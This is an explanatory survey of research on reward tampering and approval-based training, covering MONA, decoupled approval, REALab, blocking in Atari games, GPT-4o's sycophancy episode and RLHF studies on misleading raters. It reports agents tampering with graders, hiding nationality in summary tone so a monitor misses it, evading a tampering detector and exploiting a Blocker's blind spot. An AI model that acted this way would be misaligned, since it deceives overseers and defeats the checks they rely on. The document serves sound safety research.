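A TAMER agent considers only its next score, not the total over time. This would help in the earlier bicycle example, where going back and forth forever gave the highest total. The agent would always prefer the 2 points for a step forward to the −1 for a step back, so it would ride to the goal. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho et al., 2017) cites earlier research in which agents often fell into such cycles when they treated human feedback as a reward to accumulate.

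MacGlashan and colleagues also tested what people's scores mean. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green cells. In the last of three rounds, every dog took the same route, which avoided the green cells but wasn't the shortest. Participants scored the first step of this route on a scale from −50 to 50. The average score was 9.8 if the dog had previously walked through the green cells, −18.3 if it had taken the same route before, and −10.8 if it had taken the shortest one.

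People therefore seem to score an action relative to how the learner usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues built the COACH algorithm on this finding. It treats the score as an advantage, meaning how much better the action and its expected consequences are than those of the policy's usual choice. Because the score already includes those consequences, COACH does not need to add later scores.

In 2014, Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take whichever action a person would rate highest after thinking about it at length. The person only has to recognise that the action is good, not come up with it.

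### The MONA objective

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops these ideas into a training method for language-model agents called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The method trains each step only on its own reward (myopic optimisation) and uses the overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later on (non-myopic approval).

| Method | What training maximises when it adjusts action aₜ in situation sₜ |
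|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | expected r(sₜ, aₜ) + γr(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ²r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + … |
| MONA | r(sₜ, aₜ) + approval(sₜ, aₜ) |

Suppose an agent can spend its first step either preparing honestly or tampering with its grader. Neither earns a reward immediately, but in the second step honest preparation leads to a reward of 1 and tampering to a reward of 2. The overseer doesn't recognise the tampering but finds it slightly odd, and gives it an approval of 0.4, compared with 0.6 for honest preparation.

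If ordinary training includes these approval scores and doesn't discount, tampering scores 2.4 and honest preparation scores 1.6, so training reinforces tampering. Under MONA, tampering scores 0.4 and honest preparation scores 0.6, so training reinforces honest preparation. The reward of 2 still reinforces whatever the agent did in the second step, but it doesn't affect the first step, so the agent doesn't learn to create the situation in which that reward is available.

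Farquhar and colleagues implement MONA by splitting each recorded episode into one-step episodes, adding the overseer's approval to the reward, and applying the usual update. Potential-based rewards normally leave the best policy unchanged because later terms cancel them. One-step episodes have no later terms, so these rewards can change the best policy. An overseer can therefore change what the agent does by using the estimated value of the next situation as approval.

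If the approval is the future proxy reward that an expert policy would earn after the action, the best MONA policy earns at least as much proxy reward as the expert, because Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA then makes a one-step improvement on the expert. If the expert already maximises the proxy reward, so does the MONA policy, and it therefore inherits any exploits the expert uses.

Scoring individual steps is not enough to get MONA's effect. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, says in episode 43 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025) that the project began as a study of process supervision, a term some researchers once used for much the same idea as MONA. The term now usually means rewarding individual steps but still training on the sum of those rewards, which leaves the incentive to tamper in place.

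### What the incentive theorem covers

Farquhar and colleagues state MONA's benefit as a theorem about a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities it directly affects. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that quantity, to something that counts towards its objective.

Under ordinary training, an action affects the next situation and, through it, later ones, and each situation affects a reward that counts towards the action. The agent therefore has a control incentive on all later situations and rewards. Under MONA, later rewards don't count towards the current action, so the action's effects through later situations don't change the objective. The agent has a control incentive only on the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the approval.

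Approval is part of the immediate reward that MONA optimises, so the agent can still benefit from misleading the overseer. MONA also does not prevent single-step exploits. Farquhar and colleagues call an exploit multi-step if it needs at least two steps, each insufficient on its own. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, a whole answer is one step, and overwriting run_tests() happens within it. There were no later rewards for MONA to ignore, so it would have made no difference. Lindner similarly points out that training chatbots on human feedback is already close to MONA, because it usually optimises a single response.

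The theorem describes incentives, not what a trained policy will do. A policy may learn the first step of an exploit because that step earns approval for some other reason, or it may already tend to exploit because of earlier training. Considering more future steps usually leads to a higher total reward, but not always. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that considers one step chooses the first path and earns 91. An agent that considers two steps compares totals of −9 and 9, chooses the second path and earns −91.

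### Writing the tests before the code

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three environments. In the two that used language models, both methods received the same step-by-step scores. The ratings of the agents' actions came from other language models in those two environments and from a computed value function in the third, rather than from people.

In the coding environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then the code. A second model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but was not told to consider how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the fraction of Gemini's tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The test score counted a tenth as much as the code score. Each method had ten runs, and the true reward came from separate, more thorough tests. Gemini was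 already good at such problems, so it was prompted to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training.

Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass. After about 500 training steps, its tests for one sorting problem were ten copies of the same already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting also made the code eight characters shorter, which added 0.016 to the reward. Later, the model usually repeated one test and returned a constant, which earned a high proxy reward but did badly on the separate tests. Models trained with MONA earned less proxy reward but did much better on the separate tests.

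It isn't obvious why the model trained with MONA avoided the easy tests, since ten copies of a correct test are all correct. Lindner told Filan that the scoring model probably gave higher scores to more thorough tests, even though its instructions didn't mention thoroughness. The researchers never tried rewarding correctness alone.

Even a slightly higher score for varied tests could be enough. Suppose the scoring model gives ten copies of a test 0.8 and a varied set 0.9. After weighting, the difference is 0.01. Ordinary training would still favour the copies if they raised the expected pass rate by more than one percentage point. Under MONA, only this 0.01 difference counts. If both sets received the same score, the outcome would depend on which tests the policy tended to write before training. Lindner considers a slight difference in scores realistic, since a person would also find ten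 identical tests odd.

A model can also write varied tests and then hard-code the expected answer to each one, which is an exploit within the second step. This happened in some runs, more often with ordinary training. MONA isn't designed to prevent it, and the researchers relied on the length penalty to discourage it.

### Loan decisions and a hidden signal

In the loan environment, the same model summarises an application and then accepts or rejects it after seeing only the summary. The designers want it to ignore the applicant's nationality, but they generated data in which the reward favours accepting all Welsh applicants and rejecting all English ones. Nationality therefore predicts the rewarded decision every time, while whether income exceeds expenses predicts it 70% of the time.

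A decision earns 1 if it matches the rewarded answer and −1 if it doesn't. A model that doesn't use nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that does can average 1. A monitor reads the summary and deducts up to 1 for mentioning or hinting at nationality.

MONA and ordinary training each had five runs. The monitor found almost nothing in either, with penalties below 0.002. Models trained with MONA earned about 0.4 for their decisions. Ordinarily trained models earned more than 0.4, so they must have used nationality. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary models' reward dropped sharply, while the MONA models' reward hardly changed.

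The ordinary models had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. One applicant had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The summary presented these finances as favourable when the application described the applicant as Welsh, but as leaving very little money to spare when it described the applicant as English.

The monitor's penalty does not seem to have caused this concealment. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still signalled nationality through tone. They think the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can produce an exploit the monitor can't detect, but weaker evidence that the penalty caused the model to hide it.

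The approval in this task also involved very little foresight. It penalised references to nationality but gave no credit for useful summaries. Lindner suggests that the MONA models did well anyway because the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so the models could repeat nearly everything relevant. Lindner expects that decisions would be worse with long applications and short summaries, unless the approval also rewarded including the relevant facts.

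### Blocking the camera

The third environment allows longer plans. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the other end of the bottom row ends the episode when it detects a box falling into the hole. Episodes last at most 50 steps. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but the proxy reward is 1 for every box pushed in, minus 0.01 per step. The exploit is to block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first.

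An exploit that takes n steps earns 2 − 0.01n, which is 1.50 even if it takes all 50 steps. Pushing in one box always earns less than 1, so the exploit is the best policy under ordinary training wherever it is possible.

To calculate approval, Farquhar and colleagues first trained an expert policy on a corrected reward that favours pushing in exactly one box. The approval for a move is the reward this expert could expect from the resulting situation. The next table compares two first moves, with illustrative step counts. The honest plan takes 10 steps and the exploit takes 24. The expert needs 9 more steps after a move towards the hole and 11 after a move towards blocking the camera.

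| First move | Reward now | Approval | MONA score | Total proxy reward of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards pushing a box into the hole | −0.01 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Towards blocking the camera | −0.01 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 1.76 |

Under MONA, the honest move scores 0.02 higher, although the exploit would eventually earn 0.86 more. The approval includes no explicit penalty for blocking the camera, but the expert would never use the blocked view, so preparing the exploit only delays the expert.

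The agent did not learn the exploit when approval was accurate and the horizon, the number of steps whose rewards count, was one. Farquhar and colleagues then increased the horizon up to the full 50 steps. As the horizon grew, the agent began exploiting first from starting positions where the exploit took few steps, and at long horizons it always exploited.

Errors in the approval can hide a gap as small as the 0.02 in the example. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, because it had to make up for worse advice by considering more real rewards. Lindner told Filan that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps still produced the intended behaviour. Noise has little effect on the longest safe horizon, which depends mainly on how many steps the exploit takes. Longer horizons were safe in a variant where blocking the camera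 took up to three boxes, but designers usually don't know how many steps an exploit they haven't found would take.

Farquhar and colleagues also removed the approval entirely. The agent then needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided the exploit better than it did with very noisy approval. So in this environment, the short horizon is the main safeguard against the exploit, and the approval mainly helps the agent solve the task.

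MONA can remove an exploit that a policy has already learned, as well as keep a policy from discovering one. In one test, a neural network that always used the exploit switched to the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as a new network needed to learn the task.

Random noise is a fairly harmless type of error, as Lindner acknowledges. An overseer who consistently preferred the first steps of exploits would be a bigger problem, but none of the noise experiments tested that case.

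### When approval depends on outcomes

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried to make approval more accurate by finding out what each action led to. They gave each summary to a frozen model, one that training no longer changes, and used the reward for that model's decision as the approval. This resembles decoupled approval, an earlier method for protecting feedback from tampering.

The summariser again learned to signal nationality through tone, although it received no credit for its own later decisions. The frozen model can earn at most 0.4 on average with a neutral summary, but up to 1 if the tone sways it towards the rewarded answer. Summaries that leak nationality therefore receive higher approval, even though no overseer has judged the leak to be a good idea.

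Ordinary training first produced a similar exploit. Early on, the model's summaries influenced a frozen model almost as much as they influenced the model in training. Later, the trained model became better than the frozen one at using its own hints. The exploit was therefore single-step at first and only later depended on coordination between the two steps.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval from safest to least safe:

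| How the overseer decides on approval | What can still earn approval |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | Only steps that fit the overseer's own plan |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Steps whose purpose the overseer can see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Exploits that the predictor expects to succeed but doesn't report as bad |
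| Finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result | Exploits that the overseer might complete unknowingly |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Most exploits that work in the simulator |
| Uses the real outcome | Everything that ordinary training rewards |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, and say they used it in their main language-model experiments. The ranking is based mostly on argument, since they tested only a few of these options.

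Filan points out that partial knowledge can be worse than either ignorance or full understanding. An overseer who doesn't see that an action leads to high reward gives it no extra approval, and one who understands the whole plan objects to it. But an overseer who correctly predicts a high reward without noticing that it comes from something bad may approve the action. For example, if an agent sets up a company and instructs it to make a profit, the overseer may be right that the company will succeed but have no idea how. Lindner agrees that designers have to avoid this kind of approval and says that the MONA team has no general method for doing so.

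### Ngo's objection

In 2020, Richard Ngo raised a related doubt about myopic training in general. Suppose an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time, and the overseer rates each paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. If the imagined book contains propaganda that persuades the overseer, the overseer approves of the first paragraph, and training reinforces a manipulative plan that spans the whole book.

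Ngo argues more broadly that overseers can train a capable agent through approval only if they can predict the consequences of its actions in detail. Predictions that detailed could mislead the overseers just as the actual outcomes could. Predictions too vague to mislead them may also be too vague to use in training the agent to do anything difficult.

In response to Filan's book example, Lindner accepted that a policy could score best under myopic training and still carry out a multi-step exploit. But Lindner argued that training is unlikely to find such a policy, because each early step would have to look at least as good to the overseer as an honest one. Filan replied with a deliberately unrealistic story about an AI that makes a mildly intoxicating chemical. The overseer approves of the chemical now because they foresee being in a good mood and giving high ratings later. Training would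 then favour slightly stronger chemicals at each step. Lindner accepted the logic and questioned only how often this would happen.

The disagreement is therefore about how often overseers' mistakes favour the first steps of exploits. MONA is less useful if they tend to, and the experiments with random noise can't settle the question.

### Learning the approval from examples

In the camera environment, the approval came from an expert that knew the task perfectly. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with approval learned from examples. One classifier estimates the probability that a move belongs to the intended behaviour, and another estimates the probability that it belongs to the exploit. The approval is the first probability minus the second.

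| Training | Exploits | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with expert approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, not from new training runs. The best run with learned approval never used the exploit, but it rarely did the task either. Its average true return was −0.363, close to the −0.50 an agent gets for using all 50 steps without delivering a box.

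Heath asks whether MONA made this agent safe or whether the approval was too weak to train any coherent policy. The results don't show which, because the learned-approval runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most configurations were run only once. The agent had barely learned to move boxes, so it is unlikely to have learned to block a camera with one.

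In the earlier test without any approval, a short horizon alone made exploits less likely. An exploit rate of zero is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the learned approval. Longer runs would be more informative, since the agent could become competent, start exploiting, or do neither.

### Good plans that nobody can foresee

MONA also discourages good plans if the overseer can't see why they are good. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. In Go, where the reward is simply winning, this would weaken play with no safety benefit.

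Filan doubts that this move is a good example, because strong players who saw it took it seriously. Some of the opening moves that Go programs discovered are better examples, since people understood them only after seeing several more moves. To measure the loss in performance, Filan suggests training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur.

Lindner expects MONA agents to surpass their overseers because judging a plan is often easier than inventing it. Lindner supervises research and often recognises good proposals without having thought of them first. But collecting approval takes a lot of work, especially if experts have to study every step. Farquhar and colleagues' MONA agents earned more of the true reward than ordinary agents did, but the test environments were designed so that the proxy reward would fail. Lindner says realistic demonstrations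 are the main thing the project lacks.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time. They recommended better monitoring first, because developers could still notice most reward hacking and correct it before it did serious harm. They saw a stronger case for MONA when developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them. Ordinary training against such a monitor may teach the agent to hide its failures. The advice depended on the stakes being low, which is harder to assume since the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

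Designers who use MONA also have to decide how much work counts as one step. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the agent can't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. For example, an overseer might let a research agent work for an hour and judge its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. The overseer must also be able to judge that hour of work accurately, because MONA doesn't protect against exploits that fit within a single step.

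## Keeping the agent from influencing its own approval

An agent trained on approval can raise its score without doing better work. It can tamper with how its approval is sent or recorded, for example by editing the file that stores the ratings, or it can influence the person who gives the ratings. MONA does not remove the incentive to do either.

### Rating an action the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, address the channel. In their model, an agent in situation s takes an action a and asks the overseer to rate an action k, called the query. The overseer's true approval is δ(s, k), but the agent receives

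observed approval = δ(s, k) + c(s′),

where s′ is the next situation and c(s′) is an offset that tampering can change. The offset depends on what the agent did, but it is the same whichever action the overseer rates. Some restriction of this kind is necessary. If the channel always replaced the rating with the same number, the agent would have nothing to learn from.

Ordinary approval training rates the action that the agent takes, so k and a are the same. Decoupled approval draws a and k independently from the same policy. The agent carries out a, the overseer rates k, and the update is

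new parameters = old parameters + step size × observed approval × direction that makes k more likely.

Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with two actions, honest work and tampering. Honest work has a true approval of 1. Tampering has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives at that step.

| Action taken | Action rated | True approval | Observed approval |
|---|---|---|---|
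| Honest work | Honest work | 1 | 1 |
| Honest work | Tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Honest work | 1 | 11 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 0 | 10 |

Ordinary approval training produces only the first and last rows, so tampering appears worth 10 and honest work 1. If the policy tampers half the time, decoupled approval makes all four rows equally likely. The average rating is 6 for honest work and 5 for tampering, which preserves the true difference of 1.

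The general proof takes two steps. Because the agent draws a and k independently, the offset's average contribution to the update is the average offset multiplied by the average direction. The direction that makes k more likely is ∇ log π(k), the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, and its average over the policy is

Σ π(k) ∇ log π(k) = Σ ∇π(k) = ∇1 = 0,

since the probabilities always add up to 1. The offset therefore disappears from the average update, however large it is. GRPO also cancels an offset that a whole group shares.

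The cancellation holds only on average, so single updates can still push the policy the wrong way. Uesato and colleagues ran the two-action example 100 times with different starting values. Decoupled approval favoured honest work on more than 80% of steps in 95 runs, and ordinary approval did so in none.

Uesato and colleagues also tested Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimated score for each action and usually takes the action with the highest score. Decoupling alone succeeded in only 15% of these runs. When tampering had the highest estimated score, the agent was more likely both to tamper and to ask about tampering, so ratings of tampering tended to coincide with the offset. They corrected this by making updates smaller for actions that the agent asks about more often, and the success rate rose to 98%.

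### Tampering with blocks in REALab

They ran a harder test in REALab, a platform that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues built to study tampering (*REALab*, 2020). REALab is a simulated three-dimensional world in which feedback reaches the agent through physical objects. The distance between two blocks represents the score, so the agent can change the score by pushing or throwing a block. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each, then stands on a sensor to unlock a door and reach a large apple worth 10.

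The approval came from a neural network trained on the true rewards rather than from people, and it did not account for tampering. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards, no access to the channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
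| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |

Most of the improvement came from optimising approval one step at a time. Agents trained on ordinary approval tampered when they came across the blocks on the way to the apples, but did not seek them out. Decoupling removed much of this tampering. With policy gradients, it reduced the rate to that of an agent with nothing to gain from tampering, which presumably hit the blocks by accident.

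An agent penalised for detected tampering can learn to evade the detector. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognise tampering, and it caught every episode of tampering by an agent it had not seen before. They then subtracted the network's estimated probability of tampering from the reward and ended the episode whenever that probability passed 0.5. The penalised agent learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without ending the episode. The difference between 84% and 78% means little because results for ordinary training varied by 20 points between seeds.

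The same detector worked well on the agent that had no access to the channel, which gained nothing by evading it, reducing tampering from 6% to 2%. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend combining detection with decoupled approval, so that tampering the detector misses earns no reward.

Decoupling matters less when the overseer already disapproves of tampering. In a second task, the network that supplied the approval had learned to avoid tampering, and every approval-trained agent tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling.

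### When tampering favours some ratings over others

The proof assumes that tampering shifts all ratings equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings and suspect that it fails even in REALab. Extending the two-action example shows how much the result depends on it. Let p be the share of steps on which the policy tampers. The table gives honest work's average lead in observed approval under four kinds of tampering.

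| Effect of tampering on the rating | Lead of honest work | Honest work is ahead if |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 to any rating | 1 | always |
| Replaces any rating with 10 | 1 − p | p is below 100% |
| Reverses the sign of any rating | 1 − 2p | p is below 50% |
| Adds 10 only to ratings of tampering | 1 − 10p | p is below 10% |

A policy that tampers 1% of the time would learn to stop in all four cases, but one that tampers half the time would learn to tamper more in the last case. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise only their own rating self-aggrandizing, and they expect decoupled approval to withstand them if the policy rarely chooses them at any step. The calculation supports this, but the tampering rate below which the policy learns to stop falls as the offset grows. With an offset of 100, the policy would have to tamper less than 1% of the time.

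Flattery is self-aggrandizing in this sense because a flattering answer raises the overseer's rating of that answer but not of the alternatives. Decoupling therefore gives little protection against it. Decoupling would help if the agent only improved the overseer's mood, because that would raise every rating.

Decoupling also makes the overseer's job harder. People have to rate an action without seeing what it leads to, because the agent took a different action. Uesato and colleagues trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate.

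### Approval before the action runs

If the overseer rates an action before the agent takes it, the action can't tamper with that rating. Uesato and colleagues describe a simple version of this approach, in which the agent sends a person a description of its next action and waits for a score before acting. They consider it impractical because somebody has to be present at every step.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had tried something close to this on three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours of training, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. If the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the researcher replaced the action with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

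| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking and a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. All were easy to avert at the last moment, so the overseer did not need to be good at the game.

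For comparison, other agents received the penalty but nobody blocked their actions. They caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but the rate never fell to zero. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most reward an agent could earn in an episode, so the best policy would never include a catastrophe.

Saunders and colleagues traced the problem in Pong to forgetting. Once an agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it saw few new examples of the penalty, and later updates partly erased what it had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. The agent attempted about 0.012 catastrophes per episode with learning switched on and 0.003 with it off. A penalty above break-even therefore determines the best policy but doesn't guarantee that a network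 will keep following it, so blocking had to continue for as long as training did.

The Blocker was reliable in Pong, where it even stopped an agent that had learned to seek out the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, the agent could exploit the game by dying at the right moment, which let it repeat part of the first level and earn more points than on the second. An early Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames. The agent then found a place at the top of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect the danger, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

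The researchers looked through the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels. After retraining, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, so some of the gaps came from human labelling errors.

Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time the method needs:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

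In Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. But an agent that already avoids catastrophes produces far fewer examples of them. With one catastrophe in 100,000 observations, collecting the same number of examples would take about 110 days. For the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge, the estimate was at least a year.

More recent work in robotics tries to reduce this burden. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that treats the start of a human intervention as a negative reward. The paper's own method gives most interventions to a second agent, which decides when to take over, what to do and when to return control. People can still step in. The second agent keeps learning alongside the policy, whereas the Road Runner Blocker stayed fixed while the policy searched for its mistakes.

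### What happened when users' ratings became a reward

Even a perfectly secure approval channel delivers only people's opinions of an answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that gave users' opinions more influence over GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update, completed on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

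The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An added reward can weaken the original one's influence without changing it. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering answer 0.6, while users give them 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer has the higher total only if the weight on users' ratings is below 1.

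OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings. In its first statement, quoted on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's tests before release did not reveal the problem. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. That trial measured thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, much the same judgements the new reward relied on, so it was likely to miss the same faults. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision and said it would block future launches over such problems even when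 user trials look good.

### Whether training makes people worse at judging answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this effect in a controlled study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the feedback usually reaches the policy through a reward model. The researchers trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The reading task had 35 evaluators, who got three minutes per answer, and the programming task had 10, who got ten minutes.

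Rewards during training were computed automatically, without human raters. In the reading task, the reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. In the programming task, a program earned the reward by passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people relied on a few simple tests of their own.

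| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved, so most of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs after the models were trained (558 seconds instead of 540), so they were not trying less hard. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators became less accurate, depending on the setting, which means the increase in errors wasn't due to a few careless people. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often.

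In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later disputed what these results show about ordinary training. They examined the code and found that it cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, although the average passage had about 5,000. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The policy could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not check its answers because it was not given the passage at all.

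They repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. They also tried shortening the policy's passages again and withholding them from the reward model, while keeping the other changes. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

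*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the review, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that popular training software often shortens its inputs, and argue that a reward model without the passage represents people who have no time to check a long document. This is a reasonable description of some raters, but the evaluators in the study had the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. The researchers also don't explain why the policy should have to answer questions about text it never received.

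The reviewers did not repeat the human study or retrain with the other reward model. They found shortened inputs in about a third of the programming cases, but would be somewhat surprised if the shortening explained most of the effect. The study is therefore good evidence that training on a poorly informed reward can make people's judgements worse, but weak evidence about how often this happens when the policy has what it needs to do the task. The reading result fits the break-even calculation because the shortened passages kept the solve rate low.

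*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar gap between satisfaction and honesty. More than 80% of a model's answers received the highest rating after RLHF, a 48% increase. But all four kinds of misleading language the study measured became more common in a shopping task, and they increased by 4% to 10% on questions about politics.

People's ratings can be unstable even when no model is being optimized for them. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people compared pairs of texts, and the experimenter secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in one dataset received ratings across the whole scale. It suggests asking people to rate the same item twice to find where they have no real preference.

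Neither result shows that a policy would learn to exploit this instability. As with automated monitors, random errors matter less than predictable ones, such as a preference for certain wording. Designers may also fail to notice the damage, because when Wu corrupted the labels used to train reward models, the reward signal halved once between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong, while scores on the standard accuracy test hardly changed.

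Replacing people with language models does not avoid the problem. Wu tested 15 models as judges. They detected almost all swaps when their earlier reasoning was still in the prompt, but missed more than half when it was removed. Under explicit social pressure, nearly all the models went along with the swapped choice.

### Showing raters how things turned out

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that raters make mistakes because they have to predict the consequences of an answer, and the answer itself influences their prediction. They propose showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate the answer, and call this hindsight feedback, as opposed to immediate feedback.

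Their main test is a simulated shop. Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. If the chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing and gets a utility of 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that one of them has 8K, the customer buys it and gets a utility of −1. The false answer earns a higher rating than the true one before delivery, when it seems more helpful, but a lower rating after the customer finds out that the television lacks 8K.

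Liang and colleagues leave the conversation out of the prompt for the model that simulates the outcome, so that the simulation doesn't repeat the chatbot's claims as facts. The chatbot can still influence what the customer buys, but not what the product turns out to be.

A large language model played both the customer and the rater during training, so these ratings did not come from people either. With immediate feedback, a small Llama model received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. With hindsight feedback, its rating was 0.41 and its true utility was 0.18. Utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, although its simulations were less accurate.

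Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

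The ratings before the outcome are almost identical, so they could not have shown which chatbot was better. The effect on sycophancy in the usual sense was much smaller. On a benchmark that measures how far answers shift with the user's stated preferences, the score was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after immediate feedback and 0.667 after hindsight feedback. The evidence for hindsight feedback is therefore stronger for false claims about products than for flattery or agreement.

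Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA, warn against using hindsight feedback for more capable systems. In their loan experiment, approval based on a frozen model's decisions brought back an exploit that ordinary MONA had prevented. They accept that the problem Liang and colleagues address is real, but describe it as a single-step problem. They would rather have overseers judge actions in advance and address single-step exploits with other methods, such as tools that help people check difficult work.

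The two positions concern different failures:

| Behaviour | Judged in advance | Judged by the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely saying that a television has 8K | High approval if the rater believes it | Low approval once the customer finds out |
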